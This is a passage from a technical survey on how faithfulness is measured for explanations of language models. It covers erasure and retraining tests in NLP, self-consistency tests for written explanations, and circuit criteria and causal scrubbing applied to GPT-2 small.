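Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already demonstrated the problem with photographs. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average value, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was evidently still there, so lost information alone doesn't explain the drop. However, the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the drop occurred because the altered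 images were unfamiliar to the original classifier, since the new classifiers may have learned to use features that the original one ignored.

The problem may be worse for text. Lyu and colleagues point out that removing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless, whereas removing a pixel hardly changes what an image shows.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. For a single trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is clear, because the researcher replaced the words and the prediction changed. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

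Hase and colleagues' own argument is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data about the words being scored. On an input unlike any in that data, the prediction depends heavily on other things, such as the random initial values of the model's weights. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

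They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The altered input is therefore always the same mask, which never occurs in the dictionary. Suppose two models differ only in their random starting weights, and after training both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20, the importance of "good" is 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

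On this view, a comprehensiveness of 0.60 still accurately measures the effect of replacing those words in that way, but it is doubtful evidence that the model had learned to rely on them.

### Retraining, replacement and training on gaps

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy, in a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The researcher removes the features that an explanation method rates as important from both the training and test data, then trains a new model and measures its accuracy. The method passes if accuracy falls further than it does when random features are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the explanations described.

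Redundancy can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation might mark only "great", but a model retrained without that word can learn the sentiment from "liked" and lose no accuracy. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore remove words in rounds and recalculate the importance scores after each round, so "liked" should be among the next words removed. They tested four kinds of importance score on eight datasets with two model architectures. No kind was consistently best, and a score's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. On one set of medical records with many redundancies, gradients passed the test only when the scores were recalculated. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the ROAR metric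 and recommends more cautious benchmarking.

Another approach keeps the model unchanged and looks for a less disruptive way to remove words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, including deleting words, replacing their embeddings with zeros and substituting the mask token. They removed random words and measured how much accuracy ten trained models retained. The two best methods were substituting the mask token and preventing the model from attending to the removed words. When BERT classified sentences from film reviews, zero embeddings reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did. A score can therefore depend substantially on the removal method, and even the best methods left the inputs partly unfamiliar to the model.

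Hase and colleagues had more success by changing the training. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced those words then made almost no difference. They do not claim to have eliminated the influence of the random starting weights.

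Scores on the erasure tests often became much worse after this training. One of Hase and colleagues' methods tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, its comprehensiveness was 55.78 points out of 100 for ordinary models and 31.62 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs it has never learned to handle. If they are right, explanations of the ordinary models scored well partly because the test inputs were unfamiliar to those models.

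The same random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, so a researcher can get an impressive score by optimizing for it directly. Some scores were negative. The best search method reached −20.76 points on the clinical-trial dataset, meaning the ordinary model was more confident when given a fragment of the text than when given the whole. The formula counts this as better than an exact match, but the higher confidence does not obviously make the fragment a more accurate account of how the model processed the full text.

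Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also train on texts with masked words, but they vary the share of masked words from 0% to 100% and leave half of each batch unmasked. They object that retraining for every test takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct label and measures a substitute for the original model. Their method can test the same model that people will use. They applied it to RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on unmasked texts.

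They also checked whether masked inputs were in-distribution for the model, using a statistical test for unusual inputs to compare its internal values on masked test texts with those on a separate set of masked texts. The masked test texts passed consistently only when the model had received the special training. A pass doesn't prove that the texts were in-distribution, because that is the test's starting assumption and a pass means only that there was too little evidence to reject it. The method also relies on RoBERTa's pretraining on masked text, so it doesn't transfer directly to models that generate text one token at a time, such as GPT-2.

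Both kinds of training on gaps make erasure scores easier to interpret, but only for models trained this way. The objection still applies to ordinary existing models. Lyu and colleagues conclude that NLP has no perfect fix.

### Incompatible evaluations

Erasure is one of six types of evaluation that Lyu and colleagues distinguish. The other five test whether an explanation obeys certain principles, helps to predict the model's decisions, stays stable under small changes, recovers a known answer, or matches human intuition. They found that researchers usually choose one type and often define faithfulness as whatever it measures, so findings from different studies are "often mutually incompatible".

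Such findings can both be correct. On the film reviews in ERASER, attention ranks first when explanations are tested for agreement with people, and LIME ranks first when they are tested by erasure. Only the erasure result concerns the model's behaviour.

Lyu and colleagues recommend defining faithfulness before the evaluation, stating the assumptions behind the test and using more than one type of test. Their preferred types exclude erasure but include tests that plant a known answer in the data. For example, a researcher assigns new labels to reviews at random, then changes every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the others. A model that learns to predict these labels must be using the articles, so a good explanation method should mark them as important. According to Lyu and colleagues, success on this test, like success on transparent classifiers, is necessary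 but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Written explanations and self-consistency

Language models can now explain their answers in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, describes a shift in research from highlights towards free-text explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before its answer. Work on highlights continues, and some methods now score pairs of words or phrases. This helps with tasks such as fact-checking, where the appearance of the same name in both the claim and the evidence may matter more than either occurrence alone.

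A written explanation may not quote the input, so researchers cannot test it by erasing every input word except the ones it marks as important. Instead, they usually alter the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In one test, they insert a word into the input, and the explanation fails if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention the word. In another, they add a hint that a certain answer is correct, and the explanation fails if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. In a third, they introduce a mistake into the chain of thought, and the explanation fails if the final answer stays the same, since the model apparently did not need the reasoning.

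Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model might produce its answers with one set of parameters and its explanations with another, and still keep the two consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Even a failed test can be hard to interpret, because an inserted word may shift the model's attention to another part of the input, and an explanation that cites that part could be accurate.

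They ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each task. On e-SNLI, the share of explanations by LLaMA 2-7b, an open model from Meta, that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. Some of this spread arises because some tests cover explanations written after the answer and others cover chains of thought written before it, but the chain-of-thought tests alone ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2 rarely reacted to any alteration, which counts as a pass when the alteration is a hint and a failure when it is an added mistake, so it scored 100% on the hint test and 0% on the test with added mistakes.

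Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that requires no edits designed to change the answer. It uses Shapley values, which estimate each input token's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to many different subsets of the input. They calculate these contributions once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compare the two lists:

CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P) ‖ C(E)),

where C(P) holds the contributions to the prediction, C(E) holds those to the explanation, and DIV is the cosine distance between them. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer and the same amounts to the explanation, the score is 1. If they contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, it is about 0.46. The measure shows whether the model drew on the same words both times, but not whether it used them in the way the explanation describes. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that it too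 measures self-consistency.

These questions remain unsettled in 2026. Sun concludes that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks and applications, and the thesis includes a framework for testing how reliable existing chain-of-thought metrics are. Parcalabescu and Frank suggest mechanistic interpretability for future work because they see no way to judge a model's explanations without examining its internal workings. They add that even then, it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer and those behind its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

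## The first criteria for language-model circuits: faithfulness, completeness, minimality

In a comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), Gabriel Goh of OpenAI's Clarity team gave an early answer to the question of when an account of a neural network's inner workings is faithful. The post described the hope of translating a network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but still faithful to the network. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether "faithful" meant that the code produced exactly the same outputs or only that it captured everything important.

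Goh replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Exactly equal outputs are nearly impossible because of how computers round numbers, so his team was interested in "effectively identical IO" (inputs and outputs). Under his working definition, an interpretable network was faithful if it could replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights, or remove weights that made no difference to accuracy, but he ruled out interpretable approximations of the network.

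A replacement can be as accurate as the original network without giving the same outputs. If each labels 90% of images correctly but they make their mistakes on different images, they disagree on 20% of the images. Goh's definition also concerns a whole network, in his team's case a vision model. A circuit leaves out most of the network by design, so researchers also need to check whether it leaves out anything that matters.

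### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this purpose and applied them to their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, each at particular token positions, and makes up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. The table shows what the heads do on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

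| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "and" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "and" and signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "for", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
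| Name mover heads | 3 | At "for", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along the direct paths to chosen components. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on.

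All three criteria compare the performance of sets of heads, so the role assigned to each head has to be tested separately. A circuit with the same 26 heads but the wrong roles would get the same scores. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, "Interpretability in the Wild" simulated each one attending entirely to a name. The name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

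### Faithfulness as a gap in performance

All three criteria use one measure of performance:

F(C) = the average of f(C(X); X) over IOI prompts X,

where C(X) is the output when every head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, and f is the logit difference between the two names. F(M) is the same average for the full model M. The first criterion, faithfulness, asks for a small gap:

|F(M) − F(C)|.

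The 26-head circuit's gap of 0.46 is 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

This result does little to single out the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues also built a "naïve" circuit with half as many heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has no backup heads or negative name movers, yet its faithfulness score is 0.1. A lower score means a smaller gap, so the naïve circuit is at least as faithful as the full one.

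### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, that can each do the same job alone. The logit difference is 3.5 if at least one of them is working and 0 if neither is. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, because ablating B leaves the logit difference at 3.5. But removing A from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the model's at 3.5, because the model still has B. The circuit {A} therefore reproduces the model's performance but omits a head the model could use.

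Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the altered model showed that other heads were now writing the name to the output. They selected the eight with the largest direct effects that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to one occurrence of the subject's name. After the ablation, the negative name movers lowered the logit difference by less, and one began to raise it.

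Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They did not test this, and they say it remains unclear why and how the model compensates.

Backup heads differ from A and B in the example, which play equal roles. On an ordinary prompt, the name movers have the largest direct effect on the answer, and the backups contribute little. A description of how the model usually reaches its answer can therefore mostly leave out the backups, but using that description to predict the effect of disabling the name movers would give the wrong result.

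### Completeness under knockouts

The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. In the example, the circuit {A} has an incompleteness score of |0 − 3.5| = 3.5 when K is {A}. The circuit {A, B} has a score of 0 for every K. When K is empty, the formula reduces to the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

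A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets found by a greedy search, which builds K one node at a time to make the score as high as possible. The random subsets and the classes had low scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

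A single such subset is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete by the definition. The subsets from the greedy search mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation, so Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what was missing. The criterion still had some use, because tests with random subsets and whole classes exposed the naïve circuit as incomplete much more easily than the 26-head circuit, although the two had similar faithfulness. The greedy search, however, found similarly high scores for both.

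### Minimality

A circuit can pass the first two tests and still contain parts that do nothing. The full model is the extreme case, since it is perfectly faithful and complete. The third criterion, minimality, therefore requires that for every node v in the circuit there is some set K of other nodes in the circuit for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In words, removing v should matter once K has gone.

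The definition includes the set K because components can be redundant. Removing A from {A, B} changes nothing while B remains, and removing B changes nothing while A remains, so both would seem unnecessary if each were tested only by removing it alone. If K is {B}, B is already removed, and removing A as well lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0, which shows that A has a function. If the circuit also contained a head D that never affected the answer, D would score 0 for every choice of K.

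For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's class as K, and for some they chose K more carefully. Every head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. This is a lenient standard, because each head needs only one set K under which it matters, and 1% of the original 3.56 is less than 0.04. The backup heads had the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues say that the choice of backups makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour, so the total of 26 heads depends partly on how many backups they chose to include.

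### Gaps in the IOI explanation

Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests. They also list several things they did not understand, including how the S-inhibition heads come to attend where they do. They omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

The circuit's largest omission is the MLP layers, which "Interpretability in the Wild" never ablated when it tested the circuit. In a preliminary experiment, ablating any one MLP layer except the first left the model still performing well, but ablating all the MLP layers after the first left it unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on components that the circuit does not include. The completeness test cannot reveal this, because the MLP layers keep running in both the circuit and the model.

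Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. To test this, they added a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. On these prompts the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. An extra sentence that repeated the subject's name instead did not have this effect, and the error rate was 0.4%.

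This experiment gives some evidence about the model's procedure as well as its performance. A system that looked up the most recent name and returned the other one would still answer "Mary", so the model's extra errors are evidence against that rule. But a system that deleted every repeated name would have no name left, and GPT-2 small was still right about three times in four, so neither rule fits on its own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the model's behavior on these prompts, and that someone could have thought of the prompts without knowing the circuit.

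### Comparison with the erasure tests

The circuit criteria resemble the NLP erasure tests, except that the researcher removes parts of the model rather than parts of the input.

| Procedure | On input words | On a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what the explanation selects | Sufficiency | Faithfulness: compare F(C) with F(M) |
| Remove what the explanation selects | Comprehensiveness | Ablate the circuit: compare F(M \ C) with F(M) |
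| Remove the same parts from the explanation and the model | No counterpart in ERASER | Completeness: compare F(C \ K) with F(M \ K) |
| Check that each selected part has a function | No counterpart in ERASER | Minimality |

Sufficiency corresponds closely to circuit faithfulness, except that its formula keeps the sign of the difference, so extra confidence improves the score. To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues take the absolute value, so a circuit that exceeds the model's logit difference by 0.5 scores as badly as one that falls short by 0.5.

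Comprehensiveness is easily confused with completeness because both concern what an explanation has left out. For circuits, the counterpart of comprehensiveness is how much performance the model loses when the circuit is ablated. This is closest to the case in Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness where K is the whole circuit. The incompleteness score is then |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, where F(∅) is the performance with every head ablated. If F(∅) is close to 0, the score is small only when the rest of the model cannot do the task. Completeness also requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when any other subset K of the circuit is ablated from both.

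Miller and colleagues group such tests by whether they intervene on the circuit or on its complement, the rest of the model. On a clean prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy performance, and ablating the complement should leave it intact. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the clean values in the circuit should restore performance, but restoring them in the complement should not improve it.

Fidelity also means something different when an explanation consists of a model's internal parts rather than words. Miller and colleagues write that "we measure faithfulness by studying the fidelity of ablated models", and one of the works they cite for the term is the survey by Guidotti and colleagues. Both compare outputs, but the interpretable model in Guidotti and colleagues' definition, such as the bank's decision tree, is a separate program that may use information the black box never had. A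 circuit consists of the model's own trained components, so those components can do whatever the circuit computes. But they may not do it in the intact model, where they receive different signals from the heads that the researcher ablated.

### Accuracy with and without the circuit

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, kept the aims of faithfulness and completeness but measured them differently. Functional faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy on the task when the rest of the model is pruned, which is equivalent to zero-ablating it. Functional completeness is the remaining model's accuracy when the circuit is pruned, which should be no better than chance.

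They object that an average of raw logit differences does not represent how people use language models, and that a few extreme prompts can distort the average. They also consider KL divergence over the whole vocabulary unsuitable, because it penalizes a circuit for changes unrelated to the task. They regard testing completeness on a small sample of subsets as an unreliable approximation to testing it on all of them.

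Accuracy avoids these problems but does not measure the size of the margin. If a circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.1 on every prompt, it would still be 100% accurate.

Yu and colleagues tested circuits that several methods found in GPT-2 small, including their own DiscoGP and Conmy and colleagues' ACDC. The table gives the results for ACDC and the version of DiscoGP that removes only edges. These circuits all keep between 2.4% and 3.2% of the model's edges. In the agreement task, the model must choose, for example, between "themselves" and "herself".

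| Task | Method | Accuracy of circuit (%) | Accuracy of complement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ACDC | 85.2 | 54.6 |
| Agreement | DiscoGP | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| IOI | ACDC | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 100 | 57.5 |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 96.6 | 0.34 |

On IOI, guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy. ACDC's circuit does only slightly better than that, and so does its complement. Because lower accuracy in the complement counts as better completeness, ACDC has a better completeness score than DiscoGP on this task, even though its circuit cannot do the task alone. Low accuracy in the complement shows that a circuit contains something the model needs, but not that it contains everything the model needs.

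Yu and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit is not functionally faithful. But the circuit they ran was the one found by ACDC, which they treat as corresponding to Wang and colleagues' circuit. ACDC searched using replacement values from other prompts. These values preserve whatever the prompts have in common, so the search could discard the components that supply this shared information. Pruning also removes what those components contribute, which may explain some of the failure.

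Yu and colleagues defend pruning by arguing that the usual replacements leave too much information in place. On IOI, they measured the cosine similarity between the original signals on the model's edges and the replacements, where 1 means that two signals point in the same direction. It averaged 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for resample ablation. But the two prompts in a pair are almost identical by design, so most of each signal should stay the same. The small remaining difference may contain all the information about which name is correct.

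DiscoGP's high scores should also be read with some care, because Yu and colleagues trained it to make the circuit reproduce the model's answers and make the complement's answers as close to uniform as possible. They measured accuracy on separate test prompts, so the scores don't just reflect memorization, but the training optimized for much the same qualities that the evaluation measured.

Removing an entire circuit can also hide a missing backup. Suppose the model answers correctly, with a logit difference of 3.5, when head E and at least one of heads A and B work, and otherwise has a logit difference of 0. E is like an S-inhibition head, A like a name mover, and B like A's backup.

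| Circuit C | Circuit alone, F(C) | Model without the circuit, F(M \ C) | Highest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {E} | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| {E, A} | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| {E, A, B} | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {E, A} passes both of Yu and colleagues' tests, because it does the task alone and the model fails when the circuit is removed, since E is then missing. Wang and colleagues' definition detects the omission of B when K is {A}, because removing A from both makes the circuit fail but not the model. Their definition is impractical to test in full, but it is more demanding.

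### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains these differences by how several components can feed into one. In an AND gate, the receiving component affects the output only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, like the one A and B form in the examples, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share.

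Which inputs a search finds depends on the type of gate. Noising starts from a clean run and corrupts one input at a time. Corrupting any input to an AND gate disables the gate, so every input appears important. Corrupting one input to an OR gate has little effect because the other still works, so a researcher may discard the corrupted input. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one input at a time. Restoring one input is enough to activate an OR gate but not an AND gate, so denoising finds the OR inputs that noising misses but misses the AND inputs that noising finds. Both procedures detect the inputs to an ADDER gate.

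From this, Chen and colleagues derive the smallest circuits that satisfy each criterion. A faithful circuit needs every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. A complete circuit needs every edge into the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge into each AND gate. One edge is enough for an AND gate because they define completeness, as Yu and colleagues do, by removing the circuit, and removing one input disables the gate. A circuit can thus be complete in this sense while omitting a component that the model needs. Such a circuit would not meet Wang and colleagues' criterion, because it fails when K is empty.

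The derivation assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. In the example with E, the OR gate's effect on the answer depends on another component, and removing E makes the model fail whether or not the circuit includes B. The rule that a complete circuit needs every edge into an OR gate therefore does not apply to gates in series.

Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three existing search methods and tested them on GPT-2 small, using IOI, agreement and year-comparison tasks. They classified edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges will be misclassified, so they had both searches keep about the same number.

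At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, circuits found by the combined search were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, but removing them damaged performance more. They also varied less between runs with different random seeds, as one would expect if noising keeps an arbitrary member of each redundant pair.

Chen and colleagues compared the edges with the head classes in the IOI circuit. They found that the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that OR gates join backup paths. The inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits are no more faithful than the existing ones.

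### Necessity and damage to other tasks

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, proposed a measure of how much the intact model depends on a circuit, which they call "kill". They ablate the circuit with values from another prompt and divide the loss in performance by the loss from ablating every component that was a candidate for the circuit. In the notation used above,

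kill = (F(M) − F(M \ C)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model, 0.5 without the circuit and −0.5 with all the candidates ablated, kill is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that removing the circuit lowers the logit difference as much as removing all the candidates. Kill is the counterpart of comprehensiveness. Like any test that removes the whole circuit at once, it can miss the omission of a backup component. In the example with E, the circuit {E, A} would score 1 even though it omits the backup B.

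A circuit may also score well because it contains components that the model needs for many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add a measure called "net", which subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − the average of max(0, killⱼ) over the other tasks j.

If the circuit above has kill values of 0.10, 0.30 and −0.20 on three other tasks, the negative value counts as 0 so that an improvement on one task doesn't cancel the damage to another. The average damage is then (0.10 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.13, and net is 0.62.

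The backup heads show why it is hard to find a circuit by testing its parts one at a time. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the backups and the name movers separately in GPT-2 small, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They compare this to a standard puzzle about causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so her throw appears to make no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly hold later components at their values on the clean prompt, so that these components cannot compensate. With this change, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60, so the backups evidently contribute on ordinary prompts too.

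Vaidyanathan and colleagues' search method, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of heads that do the most damage when ablated together. They compared it with MAttr, a method that ablates the complement during training, on 15 model-task combinations, using attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With default settings, JuntaLearner scored higher on kill in 12 combinations and on net in 13, while MAttr scored higher on faithfulness in 8. Each method did best on the kind of test closest to its training objective. They conclude that the circuit that best recovers a behaviour need not be the one that best disables it.

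Some circuits with high necessity were not specific to their tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG, a method that estimates each component's effect from gradients, matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks. But its net score was negative on three of them because it tended to select the same heads regardless of the task.

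## Testing a stated hypothesis: causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and statistical tests

Wang and colleagues' three criteria do not test the roles they assigned to the heads in the IOI circuit. To test these roles, researchers first have to describe them precisely enough to derive predictions. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are two ways of doing this. A third approach assigns no roles to the parts and instead tests whether the circuit as a whole meets formal standards.

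### Causal scrubbing on a small example

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) proposed the first method. A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that people can read, and a correspondence that pairs each node of the simpler graph with a node of the model. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired part of the model is irrelevant to the behaviour.

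The example is a tiny network that receives three numbers. The right answer is "true" whenever the first or second number is greater than 3. Components A, B and C feed into D, which feeds into the output. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether A or B succeeded, while C and the third number are irrelevant.

If this is correct, two kinds of replacement should do no harm. A's output on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its output on (8, 0, 4), since the first number is greater than 3 in both. And anything irrelevant can take its value from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. For the input (5, 6, 7), a run might go as follows:

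1. D should be true, so the researcher picks another input at random for which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4). A's check succeeds on this input and B's fails.
2. For A, the researcher picks an input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 6). Only the first number should matter to A, so the other two come from a further random input, such as (7, 2, 9). A therefore runs on (4, 2, 9).
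3. For B, the researcher picks an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (9, 1, 5), and takes the other two numbers from (2, 8, 0). B runs on (2, 1, 0).
4. C runs on any random input.
5. D combines the three results, and the researcher compares the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

Under the hypothesis, A succeeds, B fails and D is true, so the answer is still right. If A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6, the intact network still gets (5, 6, 7) right, because B detects the 6. But in the scrubbed run, A receives a 4 and B receives a 1, so both fail and the answer is wrong. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss this mistake in the hypothesis, because the circuit of A, B and D contains everything that matters and ablating C changes nothing.

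The researcher repeats the procedure on many inputs and averages the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Redwood Research puts the result on a scale where the intact model scores 100% and a model scored against randomly shuffled labels gets 0%:

performance recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model)).

If the three losses are 2.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the hypothesis recovers 1.6 / 2.0 = 80% of the performance.

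### Scrubbing two real hypotheses

Chan and colleagues first tested a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence opens with "(" and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Two further claims described how these heads get their information. Testing the first claim together with the second recovered 88% of the performance, and testing it with the third recovered 84%. Testing all three together recovered 72%. The full hypothesis is the most specific, so it permits the most replacements, and a single scrubbed run can combine pieces of up to 51 inputs. Chan and colleagues conclude that the full hypothesis is subtly wrong in several ways.

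The second test concerned induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it should predict "ley". In the standard account of a two-layer model, a second-layer head finds the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and copies it. Chan and colleagues' first version of this account recovered only 35% of the performance. They then revised it to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more first-layer information reach the head, and describe three first-layer heads separately. The revised version recovered 86%.

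We would expect some of that improvement from any revision that lets more information through, because the researcher replaces fewer signals. A hypothesis that represents the whole model as a single node permits no damaging replacements, so it recovers 100% but explains nothing. A percentage from causal scrubbing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis was.

### What a pass leaves open

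Even a specific hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and be wrong, because the method tests only whether the model treats certain inputs as equivalent. If the first number in every available input were either 1 or 8, "greater than 3" and "even" would divide the inputs the same way, and the test could not show which one A detects. The data may also be too sparse to test a hypothesis. Chan and colleagues give the example of a property that requires particular names at six specified positions in a text. Probably only one text on the web has this property, so there is no other text to swap in.

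Errors in a hypothesis can also cancel out. In the IOI circuit, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. A hypothesis that omits them raises that score, which may hide the loss from another component that it wrongly omits. Sampling two signals separately can also make a hypothesis look better than it is, by reducing noise. If two heads add the same noise, either +1 or −1, their sum is always +2 or −2, with a mean square of 4. If the researcher takes the two values from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the mean square falls to 2, so the scrubbed model has less noise than the real one.

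Chan and colleagues propose handling such cases by letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. The adversary could then expose anything important that the hypothesis had left out.

Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the report, later commented that this was because causal scrubbing is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, and because the field puts little effort into validating its explanations. He thought the explanations really were bad, and said that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. The team had got only mediocre results on IOI and gave up interpretability research a few months later. Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing on toy models with some success, including an account of modular arithmetic that held up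 well.

### Causal abstraction and the carried one

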